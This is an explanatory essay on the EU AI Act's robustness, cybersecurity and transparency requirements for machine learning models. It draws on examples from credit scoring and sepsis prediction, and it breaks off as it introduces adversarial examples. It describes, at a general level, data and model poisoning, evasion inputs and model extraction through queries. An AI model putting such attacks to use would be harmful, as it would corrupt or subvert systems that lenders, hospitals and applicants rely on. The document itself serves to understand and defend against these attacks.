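# Robustness, explainability and security of machine learning models as unresolved requirements under AI regulation

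## What the law requires of machine learning models, and why the requirements are called unsolved

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer derives the rule for a task from examples. Banks use machine learning models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and hospitals use them to look for tumours in scans. In the European Union, such uses fall under the Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), a regulation in force since 1 August 2024. Among other things, the Act requires a system in a sensitive use to keep working when conditions change (robustness), to withstand attempts to manipulate it (cybersecurity), and to produce output that the people in charge of it can make sense of (transparency, which overlaps with what researchers call explainability).

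*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a computer science conference paper, describes the Act as making some ethical principles legally binding for high-risk systems. Computer science has only partial methods for robustness, explainability and security, so the law will hold companies to requirements that researchers still describe as unsolved.

### How a learned model differs from a program

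In ordinary software for deciding on consumer loans, a bank's programmer might write a rule that refuses a loan if repayments on existing debts exceed 40 per cent of income. The rule is one line of code, so an auditor can find it, ask who chose 40, and work out how it affects any applicant.

A learned model starts from the bank's records of old loans: what the bank knew about each borrower at the time, and whether the borrower repaid. An engineer picks a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. A very small one, with invented figures, might look like this:

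z = −3 + 4d + 0.8m − 0.1y

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here d is the share of income that already goes to debts, m the number of missed payments in the past two years, y the years in the current job, and p the estimated probability that the borrower will default. The computer, not a person, set parameters such as the 4 and the 0.8 through a process called training. It began with arbitrary values. It then calculated p for every old loan, measured how far the estimates were from the actual outcomes, adjusted each parameter slightly to reduce the total error, and repeated these steps many thousands of times.

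An applicant with d = 0.35, one missed payment and four years in the job gets z = −1.2 and p of about 23 per cent. If the bank refuses everyone above 20 per cent, it will refuse this applicant. Without the missed payment, p would be about 12 per cent and the bank would accept the application.

An engineer can still understand a model of this size by reading its parameters, because each missed payment adds 0.8 to z for every applicant. A neural network repeats the same sort of arithmetic in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before and, in a common design, passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. With twenty facts about the applicant, two layers of 100 units and one output, the network has 12,301 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The effect of a missed payment now depends on the other nineteen facts, because they help determine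 which units pass on zero. The engineer can print every parameter, but no single one gives the effect of a missed payment.

This is why access to a model differs from understanding it. In *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020) separate three levels of transparency: the model's operations and parameters, how it was made (data, objective, training procedure), and the reasons behind its outputs. Developers of open-source models usually publish the parameters, and research papers describe part of how the models were made. The researchers write that the third level is in general "not achieved in current AI systems". Small formulas like the one above are an exception.

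Training also reinforces any pattern that fits the old loans. If people who applied at three in the morning happened to default more often, the network may use the hour of application, whether or not it has anything to do with repayment. Hamon and colleagues write that there is "no strong guarantee that these correlations are meaningful".

### The three properties in a credit model

Suppose the bank trained its model on loans made while interest rates were low. When rates rise, households that would have coped two years earlier start to miss payments, and the model's unchanged parameters now produce estimates that are too optimistic. Errors can also arise when a supplier of income data switches from monthly to annual figures, making every applicant's income appear twelve times higher. A robust system keeps its errors within acceptable bounds through such changes, which involve no attacker,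 or at least detects the problem and stops.

Security concerns people who deliberately manipulate or copy the model. An applicant who finds out that the model gives weight to the number of open accounts can close two of them the week before applying, without becoming any more able to repay. A broker could do this as a business for hundreds of clients. An insider might slip false repayment records into the training data. A competitor might send thousands of made-up applications through the bank's website and rebuild the model from the answers.

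The people who use the output or are affected by it also need to understand it. A loan officer who sees "23 per cent" needs to know what the figure means and when to distrust it, and a refused applicant wants a reason. Hamon and colleagues call explainability and robustness "largely intertwined", since engineers ordinarily establish that a mechanism is reliable by understanding it. If the bank used a written rule, it could discover the trick with the closed accounts by reading its own code, but with the network it has to experiment, as the broker does, and the broker may find the trick first.

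### What the AI Act requires

The Act places its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I and that an outside body must check. Medical devices are the usual example. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes scoring the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception for detecting fraud.

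The duties apply to the whole AI system, which includes the model, data feeds, interface and safeguards. Most fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. A bank that builds a scoring system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

*Article 15*, on the European Commission's AI Act website, covers both robustness and cybersecurity. Its first paragraph requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's lifecycle. *Recital 74*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, which guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. Because the requirement covers the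 whole lifecycle, the credit model's provider cannot defend it by showing only that it performed well at launch.

Paragraph 4 deals with accidents and requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise inside the system or in its surroundings, particularly from contact with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. *Recital 75*, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it detects certain anomalies. The bank's provider can therefore try to make the model itself handle strange inputs, or build a check that catches an income twelve times the usual figure and sends the file to a person. The law permits the check, which is the better engineering choice for many faults, but it only catches anomalies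 that somebody anticipated.

The same paragraph requires providers of systems that go on learning after release to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. In credit scoring, for example, a bank sees repayment only from people it lent to. If the model wrongly refuses most applicants from one district, the bank will have few repayment records from there to correct the mistake, and retraining on the new records leaves it in place or makes it worse.

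Attackers come in at paragraph 5, under which high-risk systems "shall be resilient" against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. The paragraph then lists weaknesses specific to AI against which the provider must, "where appropriate", take measures:

- data poisoning, which is tampering with the training data, like the insider's false repayment records;
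- model poisoning, the same thing done to a ready-made component that the provider trains further;
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion: inputs that someone designs so that the model errs;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract the training data or the model;
- model flaws, which the paragraph leaves unexplained.

The measures must cover every stage of an attack, from prevention and detection to response and repair. The article's wording varies. Paragraph 1 uses "appropriate", paragraph 4 uses "as resilient as possible", and paragraph 5 starts with "resilient" but uses "appropriate" for the technical solutions. Lawyers disagree about how much these differences matter.

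Paragraph 2 says that the Commission "shall", together with measurement and benchmarking bodies, "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies" for accuracy and robustness. This suggests that legislators thought adequate methods did not yet exist. The provision does not name cybersecurity, which is covered only if it counts among "other relevant performance metrics".

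The main provision for people who work with the system is *Article 13*, in the European Commission's text. The system's operation must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions for use that state the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that deployers can expect, and any known circumstances that may change them. The provider of the credit model must therefore declare a level of robustness, although the Commission is still supposed to encourage the development of methods for measuring it. The requirement on explanation is weaker. The instructions must describe the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable", so, read literally, the provider of a system with no such capabilities has nothing to describe.

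*Article 14*, from the same European Commission source, covers human oversight. Paragraph 4 requires the provider to deliver the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, spot anomalies, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output (automation bias), interpret the output correctly, decide to disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, so the drafters expected some to remain. The overseer is to interpret the output taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", so the requirement depends on whatever tools exist. Hamon and colleagues had already seen the difficulty in data protection law, under which a person may demand human review of an automated decision. Supervision works only if the reviewer can assess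 what the algorithm did. A loan officer given a score of 23 per cent and no reasons can override it, but it is hard to say on what basis.

*Article 86* in the European Commission's text lets people obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on a listed high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers adverse to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, such as a bank, must provide the explanation even if it bought the model and has never seen its internals. Other EU law takes precedence where it already grants the same right.

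Different rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the very capable models behind products such as chatbots. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires their providers to evaluate the model with protocols that reflect the state of the art, conduct and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Providers must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article has no equivalent of Article 15's resilience clauses and does not require outputs to be interpretable. If a software firm builds a credit-scoring system on such a model, the model's provider must test and protect the model, while the firm must make the system robust.

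### How the Act sets the required level

None of these clauses contains a number. The level comes out of three provisions that work together.

Under *Article 8* in the European Commission's edition, providers must meet the requirements taking into account the intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider therefore need not supply a defence that nobody knows how to build. But the duty becomes stricter as methods improve, so a protection that was adequate in one year may fall short a few years later. The words "generally acknowledged" presumably mean that a new research result does not immediately create an obligation.

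*Article 9*, also from the European Commission, sets out a procedure. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for both proper use and foreseeable misuse, and reduces them through design "in as far as technically feasible". It adds controls for risks it cannot eliminate, informs the deployer and, where appropriate, offers training. The residual risk that remains must be at a level that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. This wording leaves open who makes the judgement, but in the first instance it will be the provider, who has to run the whole process.

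The Act also requires the provider to test before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the purpose, but it does not set the threshold values. The credit-scoring firm must therefore set its own in advance. It could decide, for example, that the default estimates may be off by no more than two percentage points on loans from a later year.

Best efforts do not seem to be enough under the text. The provider must reduce a risk as far as is technically feasible, and the risk that remains must also be acceptable. A system with the best available defences may still carry too much risk for its purpose, and the consistent conclusion is then that it should stay off the market. However, paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate information, so someone could argue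 that a risk no technique can reduce falls outside the article altogether. I find no sign that the drafters wanted that result, which would exempt the failures that matter most, but the wording allows the argument.

### When the requirements apply

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for listed uses, such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contains Articles 8 to 15, now applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation was signed on 8 July, was published on 24 July and entered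 into force on 27 July.

The postponement does not affect Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025, or Article 86, which is in a later chapter. The right to an explanation under Article 86 has therefore formally existed since 2 August 2026, but its practical value before December 2027 is less clear because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

If a provider lawfully puts a scoring system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under the amending regulation, a high-risk system that fulfils the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act.

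In the recitals, the legislators cite the late arrival of technical standards as a prominent reason for the delay. Providers were supposed to use those standards to determine what level is appropriate.

### Why the problems count as open

Hamon and colleagues warned in 2020 that the rapid industrial uptake of AI should not hide "the lack of efficient measures to mitigate the risks", and called these questions "still open problems in the scientific community". Their report is scientific advice rather than Commission policy, and it is old for this field. But a recital in a binding European Union act of 2026 uses similar terms, listing unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency among the "specific risks inherent to AI systems". Inherent risks may still be fixable, and the same recital presents the Act's requirements as the way to address them.

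One reason the requirements are called unsolved is that researchers do not agree on what the words mean. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, surveyed work on robustness and found it "with different interpretations across domains and contexts"; they aimed partly to reconcile the terminology. Researchers may call a credit model robust because it stays accurate in a recession, or because it can handle typing errors or applicants who try to deceive it. A method that achieves one of these may do nothing for the others.

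Hamon and colleagues observe that most methods for explaining AI systems rest on no formal definition of an explanation. In their example, a university's system refuses a student a scholarship and lists changes that would have altered the result. One alternative is a mathematics score above 11 together with a class average in physics below 11. The student already had 12 in mathematics, and the class average in physics was 13. The statement may be true of the system, but it is poor advice because the only unmet condition depends mostly on other students' scores. Whether it is a good explanation depends on what explanations are for, and the researchers whose work they review disagree about that.

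Measurement would be hard even with agreed definitions. Hamon and colleagues give the example of a model that detects tumours by turning a probability into a yes or no at some threshold. Lowering the threshold means the model misses fewer tumours but raises more false alarms. Some measures summarise performance across all thresholds, but they concede that fixing the value at which performance becomes acceptable "may turn out to be problematic". The bank has the same problem with its 20 per cent. Any single metric is also a proxy for the real aim, and engineers who optimise it can end up with a high score and a model unsuited to the task.

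The choice of test cases matters as much. Drawing on clinical trials, the report recommends validation on data from another time and another place, and warns of spectrum bias, where the test contains mostly easy cases. If the provider tests 10,000 randomly drawn applications and finds no serious error, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3 in 10,000, because at that rate a test of this size would find none only 5 per cent of the time. The conclusion holds for applicants drawn from the same population. The test provides little evidence about next year's applicants if the economy turns, and none about an attacker, who chooses applications deliberately and needs only one that works.

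The main difficulty with defences is that attackers can adapt to them. Keeping the model secret does not help much. According to Hamon and colleagues, an attacker can approximate a hidden model through a limited series of well-designed queries and attack it about as successfully as with full knowledge, and inputs that fool one model often fool another. Once a filter against suspicious applications is in the product, the broker can probe it, learn what it catches and design around it. Passing a test against past attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks. Hamon and colleagues list remedies that include cleaning the training data, more robust forms of training, extensive testing and formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a model has some property. They still considered the problem open, and no general defence since has removed the adaptive attacker's advantage.

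Finally, some limits can be proved. If a credit model approves one applicant and refuses another, its decision must change somewhere on the straight line between their figures, assuming for simplicity that all the inputs can vary smoothly, as income nearly does. If that line is divided into a million equal steps, at least one step changes the decision, and with more steps the decisive change becomes as small as one likes. So no model that makes distinctions can be stable against small changes everywhere. This is also true of the written rule about 40 per cent of income, but with that rule the bank knows where the boundary is and can send borderline cases to a person. In a network with thousands of parameters, the boundary may pass close to ordinary applicants without anyone having noticed.

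However many old loans the bank has on record, infinitely many formulas fit all of them but disagree elsewhere. Given one formula that fits, an engineer can make another by adding any function that equals zero at each recorded loan. The bank therefore can't determine from its records alone which formula to trust for an applicant unlike any it has seen. The engineer has to make assumptions to choose one, such as assuming a particular form or preferring smooth formulas, and how well the choice works depends on whether next year's borrowers fit those assumptions.

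## Keeping performance when conditions change

Training a credit model lowers its average error on past loans, but the error may be much higher in a population with a different mix of applicants. Suppose a model errs on 5 per cent of salaried applicants and 40 per cent of self-employed ones, and the self-employed make up 2 per cent of the records. The average error is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 40 = 5.7 per cent. Halving the errors on the self-employed would lower it by only 0.4 percentage points, so training puts little weight on them. If the bank then takes over a lender with equal numbers of salaried and self-employed customers, the error rate on those customers is 22.5 per cent, although the model's parameters have not changed.

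A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of an outcome given those inputs, P(Y|X), does not. For example, the bank gets more self-employed applicants, who repay as reliably as earlier self-employed applicants with the same figures. Under label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, but the cases with that outcome look the same as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) itself, such as when rising interest rates change how likely the credit model's borrowers are to repay, given the same figures.

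Label shift can make a model's positive results less reliable even when the model identifies each class as accurately as before. For example, a medical test might flag 90 per cent of sick people (its sensitivity) and clear 90 per cent of healthy people (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 20 per cent have the disease, the test would flag 180 of the 200 sick people and 80 of the 800 healthy people. The share of flagged patients who are sick, called the positive predictive value, would be 180 in 260, or 69 per cent. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 2 per cent have the disease, the test would flag 18 of the 20 sick people and 98 of the 980 healthy people, and the positive predictive value would fall to 18 in 116, or 16 per cent.

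A clinic that knows its own disease rate can correct for this. A flag multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1 = 9 in both places, from 1:4 to 9:4 in the first and from 1:49 to 9:49 in the second. The clinic cannot use old records to correct for concept drift in this way, because they contain the old relation between inputs and outcomes.

### Testing models away from home

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers compared the model's scores with their own patients' outcomes in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of 38,455 hospitalisations. About one in eight of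 the hospitalisations with alerts involved sepsis, and the model missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 from three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754.

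Differences between hospitals do not account for the whole gap between the model's claimed and measured accuracy. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input, and doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from suspicions doctors already had.

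Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, after each had tuned it on its own past patients. It did much better than the first version, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. But to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, and only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count by then, which removed 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases.

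In Michigan, 13 per cent of the sepsis model's alerts were correct, against 20 per cent at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The model wrongly flagged 17 per cent of Michigan's patients without sepsis but only 4 per cent of Cleveland's. This outweighed the effect of Michigan's higher sepsis rate (4.1 against 1.8 per cent of the encounters analysed), which would otherwise have made its alerts more reliable. Wong and colleagues suspect that sepsis is harder to predict in the more complex patients of specialist hospitals. A hospital cannot infer its own error rate from another hospital's results, even after local tuning.

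Hospitals differ in many ways at once, but accuracy can fall even when conditions barely change. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested image models on new photographs chosen to closely match the old ones. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare such models. The team collected 10,000 new test photographs from the same website and period, using the same labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, of which sampling error could explain about one, and the best model fell from 83 to 72 per cent. Slightly harder photographs are a more likely cause than years of tuning models against the same test. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate photographs, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level. If tuning had inflated the old scores, the newest models,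 which followed the most tuning, should have lost the most accuracy, but they tended to lose less, and the ranking hardly changed.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. In one, a model learns to recognise tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is then tested on slides from another. Accuracy was 93.2 per cent at the familiar hospitals and 70.3 per cent at the new one, though the new hospital's slides might simply be harder. For several other datasets, the researchers ruled out this explanation by adding data from the new conditions to the training set. Accuracy at finding wheat heads in photographs from new regions, for example, then rose from 49.6 to 63.3 per cent. The benchmark does not show how often shifts do harm, because the researchers chose datasets on which performance dropped and left out others, such as online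 reviews by new users, on which it held up.

### Current models

Developers now train models on far more varied data, which has made some older tests less informative. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that a standard set of corrupted photographs relies on blur, noise and similar faults, which web-scale training data already contain. A good score may only mean that the model has seen such faults before. They designed six artificial distortions, one of which rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people on them. Many models did badly, but the best matched or beat the best human observers. This is real progress on covariate shift, but the distortions don't change the correct label, so the result doesn't show whether models can handle other kinds of shift.

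Models for medical images still pick up differences between hospitals. Pathology foundation models are large networks that turn a tissue image into a list of numbers, which other developers use to build diagnostic tools. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined 20 of them and found that a simple classifier could identify an image's hospital from these numbers with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy. Hospitals use different stains and scanners, so if one hospital contributes mostly malignant cases, a tool can learn to recognise its stain instead of the disease.

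To see which signal dominates, the researchers computed a margin for each image:

margin = (h − b) / (h + b)

The margin compares b, an image's average distance to the five nearest images with the same biology from other hospitals, with h, its average distance to the five nearest images with different biology from the same hospital. It is negative when h is smaller than b, which means that the hospital outweighs the biology. On the main dataset, the share of images with a margin of zero or less ranged from 9 per cent for one model to 99 per cent for another. As hospital and diagnosis coincided more often in the data used to train classifiers, the models with lower typical margins lost more accuracy.

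Developers can reduce the effect. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training to make models less sensitive to stain and scanner differences raised a related index by 0.05 to 0.37 in every model tried, towards a plateau of about 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. The models lost little of their ability to tell tissue classes apart.

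For language models, the changed condition may be the way a person describes something. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) used 1,000 cases from medical exam questions, each retold once in a clinician's voice and twice in a patient's. The 12 open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, lost 9.6 points of accuracy on the patients' versions. In one dementia case, the clinical text read "no hallucinations", while the patient spoke of not seeing phantoms or spirits. Eight of 11 models chose the right disease from the clinical text, but 8 of 11 chose a disease characterised by hallucinations when given the patient's words.

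Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, found nearly the opposite. Xia rewrote 400 real hospital cases in six styles, including those of anxious, dialect-speaking and poorly educated patients, and submitted each version as a complete record. The accuracy of five frontier models varied by less than 3 points across the styles. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, stayed between 97.5 and 98.2 per cent on the Chinese versions.

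More capable models may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Two models with 4 billion parameters in Xia's test showed no significant effect of style either, although their answers varied so much from run to run that a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The patients in Singh and colleagues' study also talked for more than twice as long as the clinician and mostly added medically relevant details, whereas Xia checked every version against a fixed list of facts. Extra narrative may therefore harm performance more than wording does. Neither study tested conversations, in which the patient's manner can influence what the model asks next.

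A model's accuracy can also stay the same while its individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that rewording the questions to four pathology models left their accuracy unchanged but altered 8 to 23 per cent of the answers, because new errors and new correct answers cancelled out. The answer for an individual patient could therefore depend on how the question was worded.

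Performance is even harder to keep when the language changes. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested medical models small enough for a clinic to run itself. They gave harmful answers to 5 per cent of questions in English and 38 per cent in Hausa, a major West African language. A second review of the ratings lowered the Hausa figure to 25 per cent. The one frontier model tested gave no harmful answers in either language, though its Hausa answers were somewhat less correct.

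### Remedies and what they assume

The most dependable remedy is more varied training data, provided the new conditions resemble something in that data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that radiology models lost up to 24 per cent of specificity at outside sites and that training on data from several centres helped. Synthetic images also helped, raising one model's AUC at outside sites from 0.836 to 0.933.

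Koh and colleagues tried three other methods, which use the domain labels in the data, such as the hospital each slide came from. CORAL penalises a network whose internal features have different averages and correlations from one domain to the next. IRM looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. Group DRO minimises the error in the worst domain instead of the average. On tumour slides from the new hospital, they scored 59.5, 64.2 and 68.4 per cent respectively, all below the 70.3 per cent of ordinary training. Group DRO did raise a toxic-comment filter's accuracy for the worst-served group from 56 to 70 per cent, but every group in that task was already present in the training data. These methods rely on the assumption that a new hospital differs from the old ones in the ways the old ones differ from each other, and a handful of hospitals gives little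 basis for that.

A developer can also convert the input into a form the model handles better. Singh and colleagues had each model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary and then answer from the summary, which cut the performance loss from 9.8 to 4.7 points among the 11 models that could do this. Telling the models to ignore the patient's manner and to reason step by step removed only about a fifth of the loss. Rewriting works only if the model can correctly restate an account it would otherwise misread, and the models sometimes invented plausible details in their summaries.

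Drift monitoring is meant to reveal errors rather than prevent them. The provider compares recent inputs with the training data, and recent outcomes with the predictions. Input checks are quick, but they miss concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs look the same. Outcome checks catch it, but with a delay. A bank, for example, may wait a year or more to learn who defaulted. Outcome checks also need many cases. If the model expects 2 per cent of 1,000 borrowers to default, the bank expects 20 defaults, give or take about 4, so 30 would be a fairly clear warning. Among 100 borrowers, the same proportional rise, from 2 defaults to 3, could easily be chance.

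A system can instead try to detect unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no method can learn to do this well in every setting, because a detector's training data contain only familiar cases. For example, two banks could have identical records but face different applicants. At the first, unfamiliar applicants will have figures unlike any on file. At the second, so many newcomers will have figures that look ordinary but mean something different that the bank does best to refer everyone to a loan officer. A method trained on identical records produces identical detectors, so it cannot come close to the best choice for both banks. Fang and colleagues also found settings in which detection is learnable, but someone still has to know that the system is in such a setting. One example is a setting where the possible inputs are finite in number,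 familiar and unfamiliar ones never overlap, and the class of detectors is rich enough.

Conformal prediction puts a number on a model's uncertainty. The system gives a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen frequency, say 90 per cent. Suppose a model sorts tissue images into several diagnoses:

1. The engineer takes 999 labelled images that played no part in training, the calibration cases.
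2. Each gets a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. The engineer sorts the scores and picks number 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900, the 900th smallest, as the threshold.
4. For a new image, the system lists every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, that means every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

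The guarantee holds if the new image is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of the 1,000 images are equally likely. Leaving ties aside, the score of its correct diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from first to last, so the probability that it falls among the lowest 900 is 900/1,000. Under this assumption, the guarantee holds for any model, though a poor model gives longer lists.

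A new scanner breaks the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases. If it makes the model less confident, so that only 75 per cent of correct diagnoses score below the threshold, the lists include the correct diagnosis 75 per cent of the time while the screen still shows 90. Even without a shift, the guarantee is only an average, so it can be met with 95 per cent for nine tenths of the patients and 45 per cent for the rest. Statisticians have extended the method to cases where conditions change. One version gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones, which works if only the mix of inputs has changed and the engineer can estimate by how much. Another adjusts the threshold as outcomes come in, so it suits daily forecasts better than five-year loans.

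### Feedback loops

Sometimes the model changes the conditions. Suppose that, of 100 patients with a certain pattern of readings, 60 would deteriorate without treatment. A model learns this pattern and raises alerts, and early treatment prevents 30 of the 60 deteriorations. The new records therefore show 30 deteriorations in 100. A model retrained on them estimates the risk at 30 per cent, and if the alert threshold is 40 per cent, the alerts stop and 60 patients deteriorate again. The retrained model fits its data well, but the data do not show what would have happened without the alerts.

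Feedback loops can also distort the evaluation. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other signs, doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders and so appear correct. The sepsis rate did not change after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small, but the researchers note that the problem has no standard solution. A bank can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see who repays, but a hospital can hardly withhold alerts at random from patients it believes to be in danger. It can, however, run a model without showing staff the alerts before putting it into use.

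The AI Act's duty on feedback loops, in Article 15(4), covers only systems that keep learning after release. A fixed model can also create a feedback loop, when people adapt to its decisions and the population comes to differ from the training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* argues that the provider of a fixed model is not exempt, because the resulting loss of accuracy may breach the general duty in Article 15(1). That seems right, because the harm to someone refused a loan does not depend on when the bank last trained its model.

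### "As resilient as possible", throughout the lifecycle

The same paper takes "appropriate level" in Article 15(1) to mean "as resilient as possible", the phrase used in Article 15(4), within the limits of the system's purpose, the state of the art and an acceptable residual risk. On that reading, a provider that tested a hospital system at only one site would find it hard to argue that more was impossible, because testing at outside sites, local tuning, monitoring and a fallback for strange inputs are all available now. It is less clear what the provider must show in figures. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that an assessment must first settle which aspect of performance should survive which changes.

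The Act also does not define consistent performance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* suggests low variance over time as one possible measure. Used alone, this would favour a model that is right 70 per cent of the time every month over a more accurate one that varies between 88 and 94 per cent. A sensible test would also need to set a minimum level of performance and tolerate some variation unrelated to changing conditions. When Xia submitted each record three times with the same settings, GPT-6.2 Astra gave the same leading diagnosis all three times in 95 per cent of cases, and the weaker GPT-6.2 Sol did so in 80 per cent.

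### Approving changes in advance

A model that stays the same while the world changes will not perform consistently, so its provider may have to update it to comply. Product law traditionally treats a significant change as a reason for new approval, which discourages updates. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device, and FDA guidance from December 2024 sets out what the plan should contain for AI devices. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks, including those of several changes combined. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without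 a new submission if each update passes the tests in the plan.

For a sepsis model, a plan might allow each hospital to retrain the model yearly, but release the new version only if it detects at least as many cases as the old one on recent patients, with no more false alarms. The FDA therefore approves the retraining procedure and its test criteria along with the model. The plan is only as reliable as the data used in those tests. In the example of the successful alerts, the retrained model would appear to perform well on the distorted records.

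The AI Act has a similar but shorter provision. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as one if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Neither scheme covers unforeseen changes. If a hospital's patients suddenly change, as in a new epidemic, the hospital has to keep using the old model, switch it off or wait for a new approval.

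## Inputs designed to cause errors

An attacker looks for a model's weak points, whereas a new scanner or a recession changes the inputs without targeting those weaknesses. Ordinary image models have weak points almost everywhere. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image models by their accuracy under attack, lists a standard network that correctly classifies 94.78 per cent of a set of small test photographs. The network gets none of them right if an attacker can shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change people hardly notice.

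Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Write x for the original photograph as a list of numbers, y for its correct label, f for the model and L for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

max L(f(x + δ), y), with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

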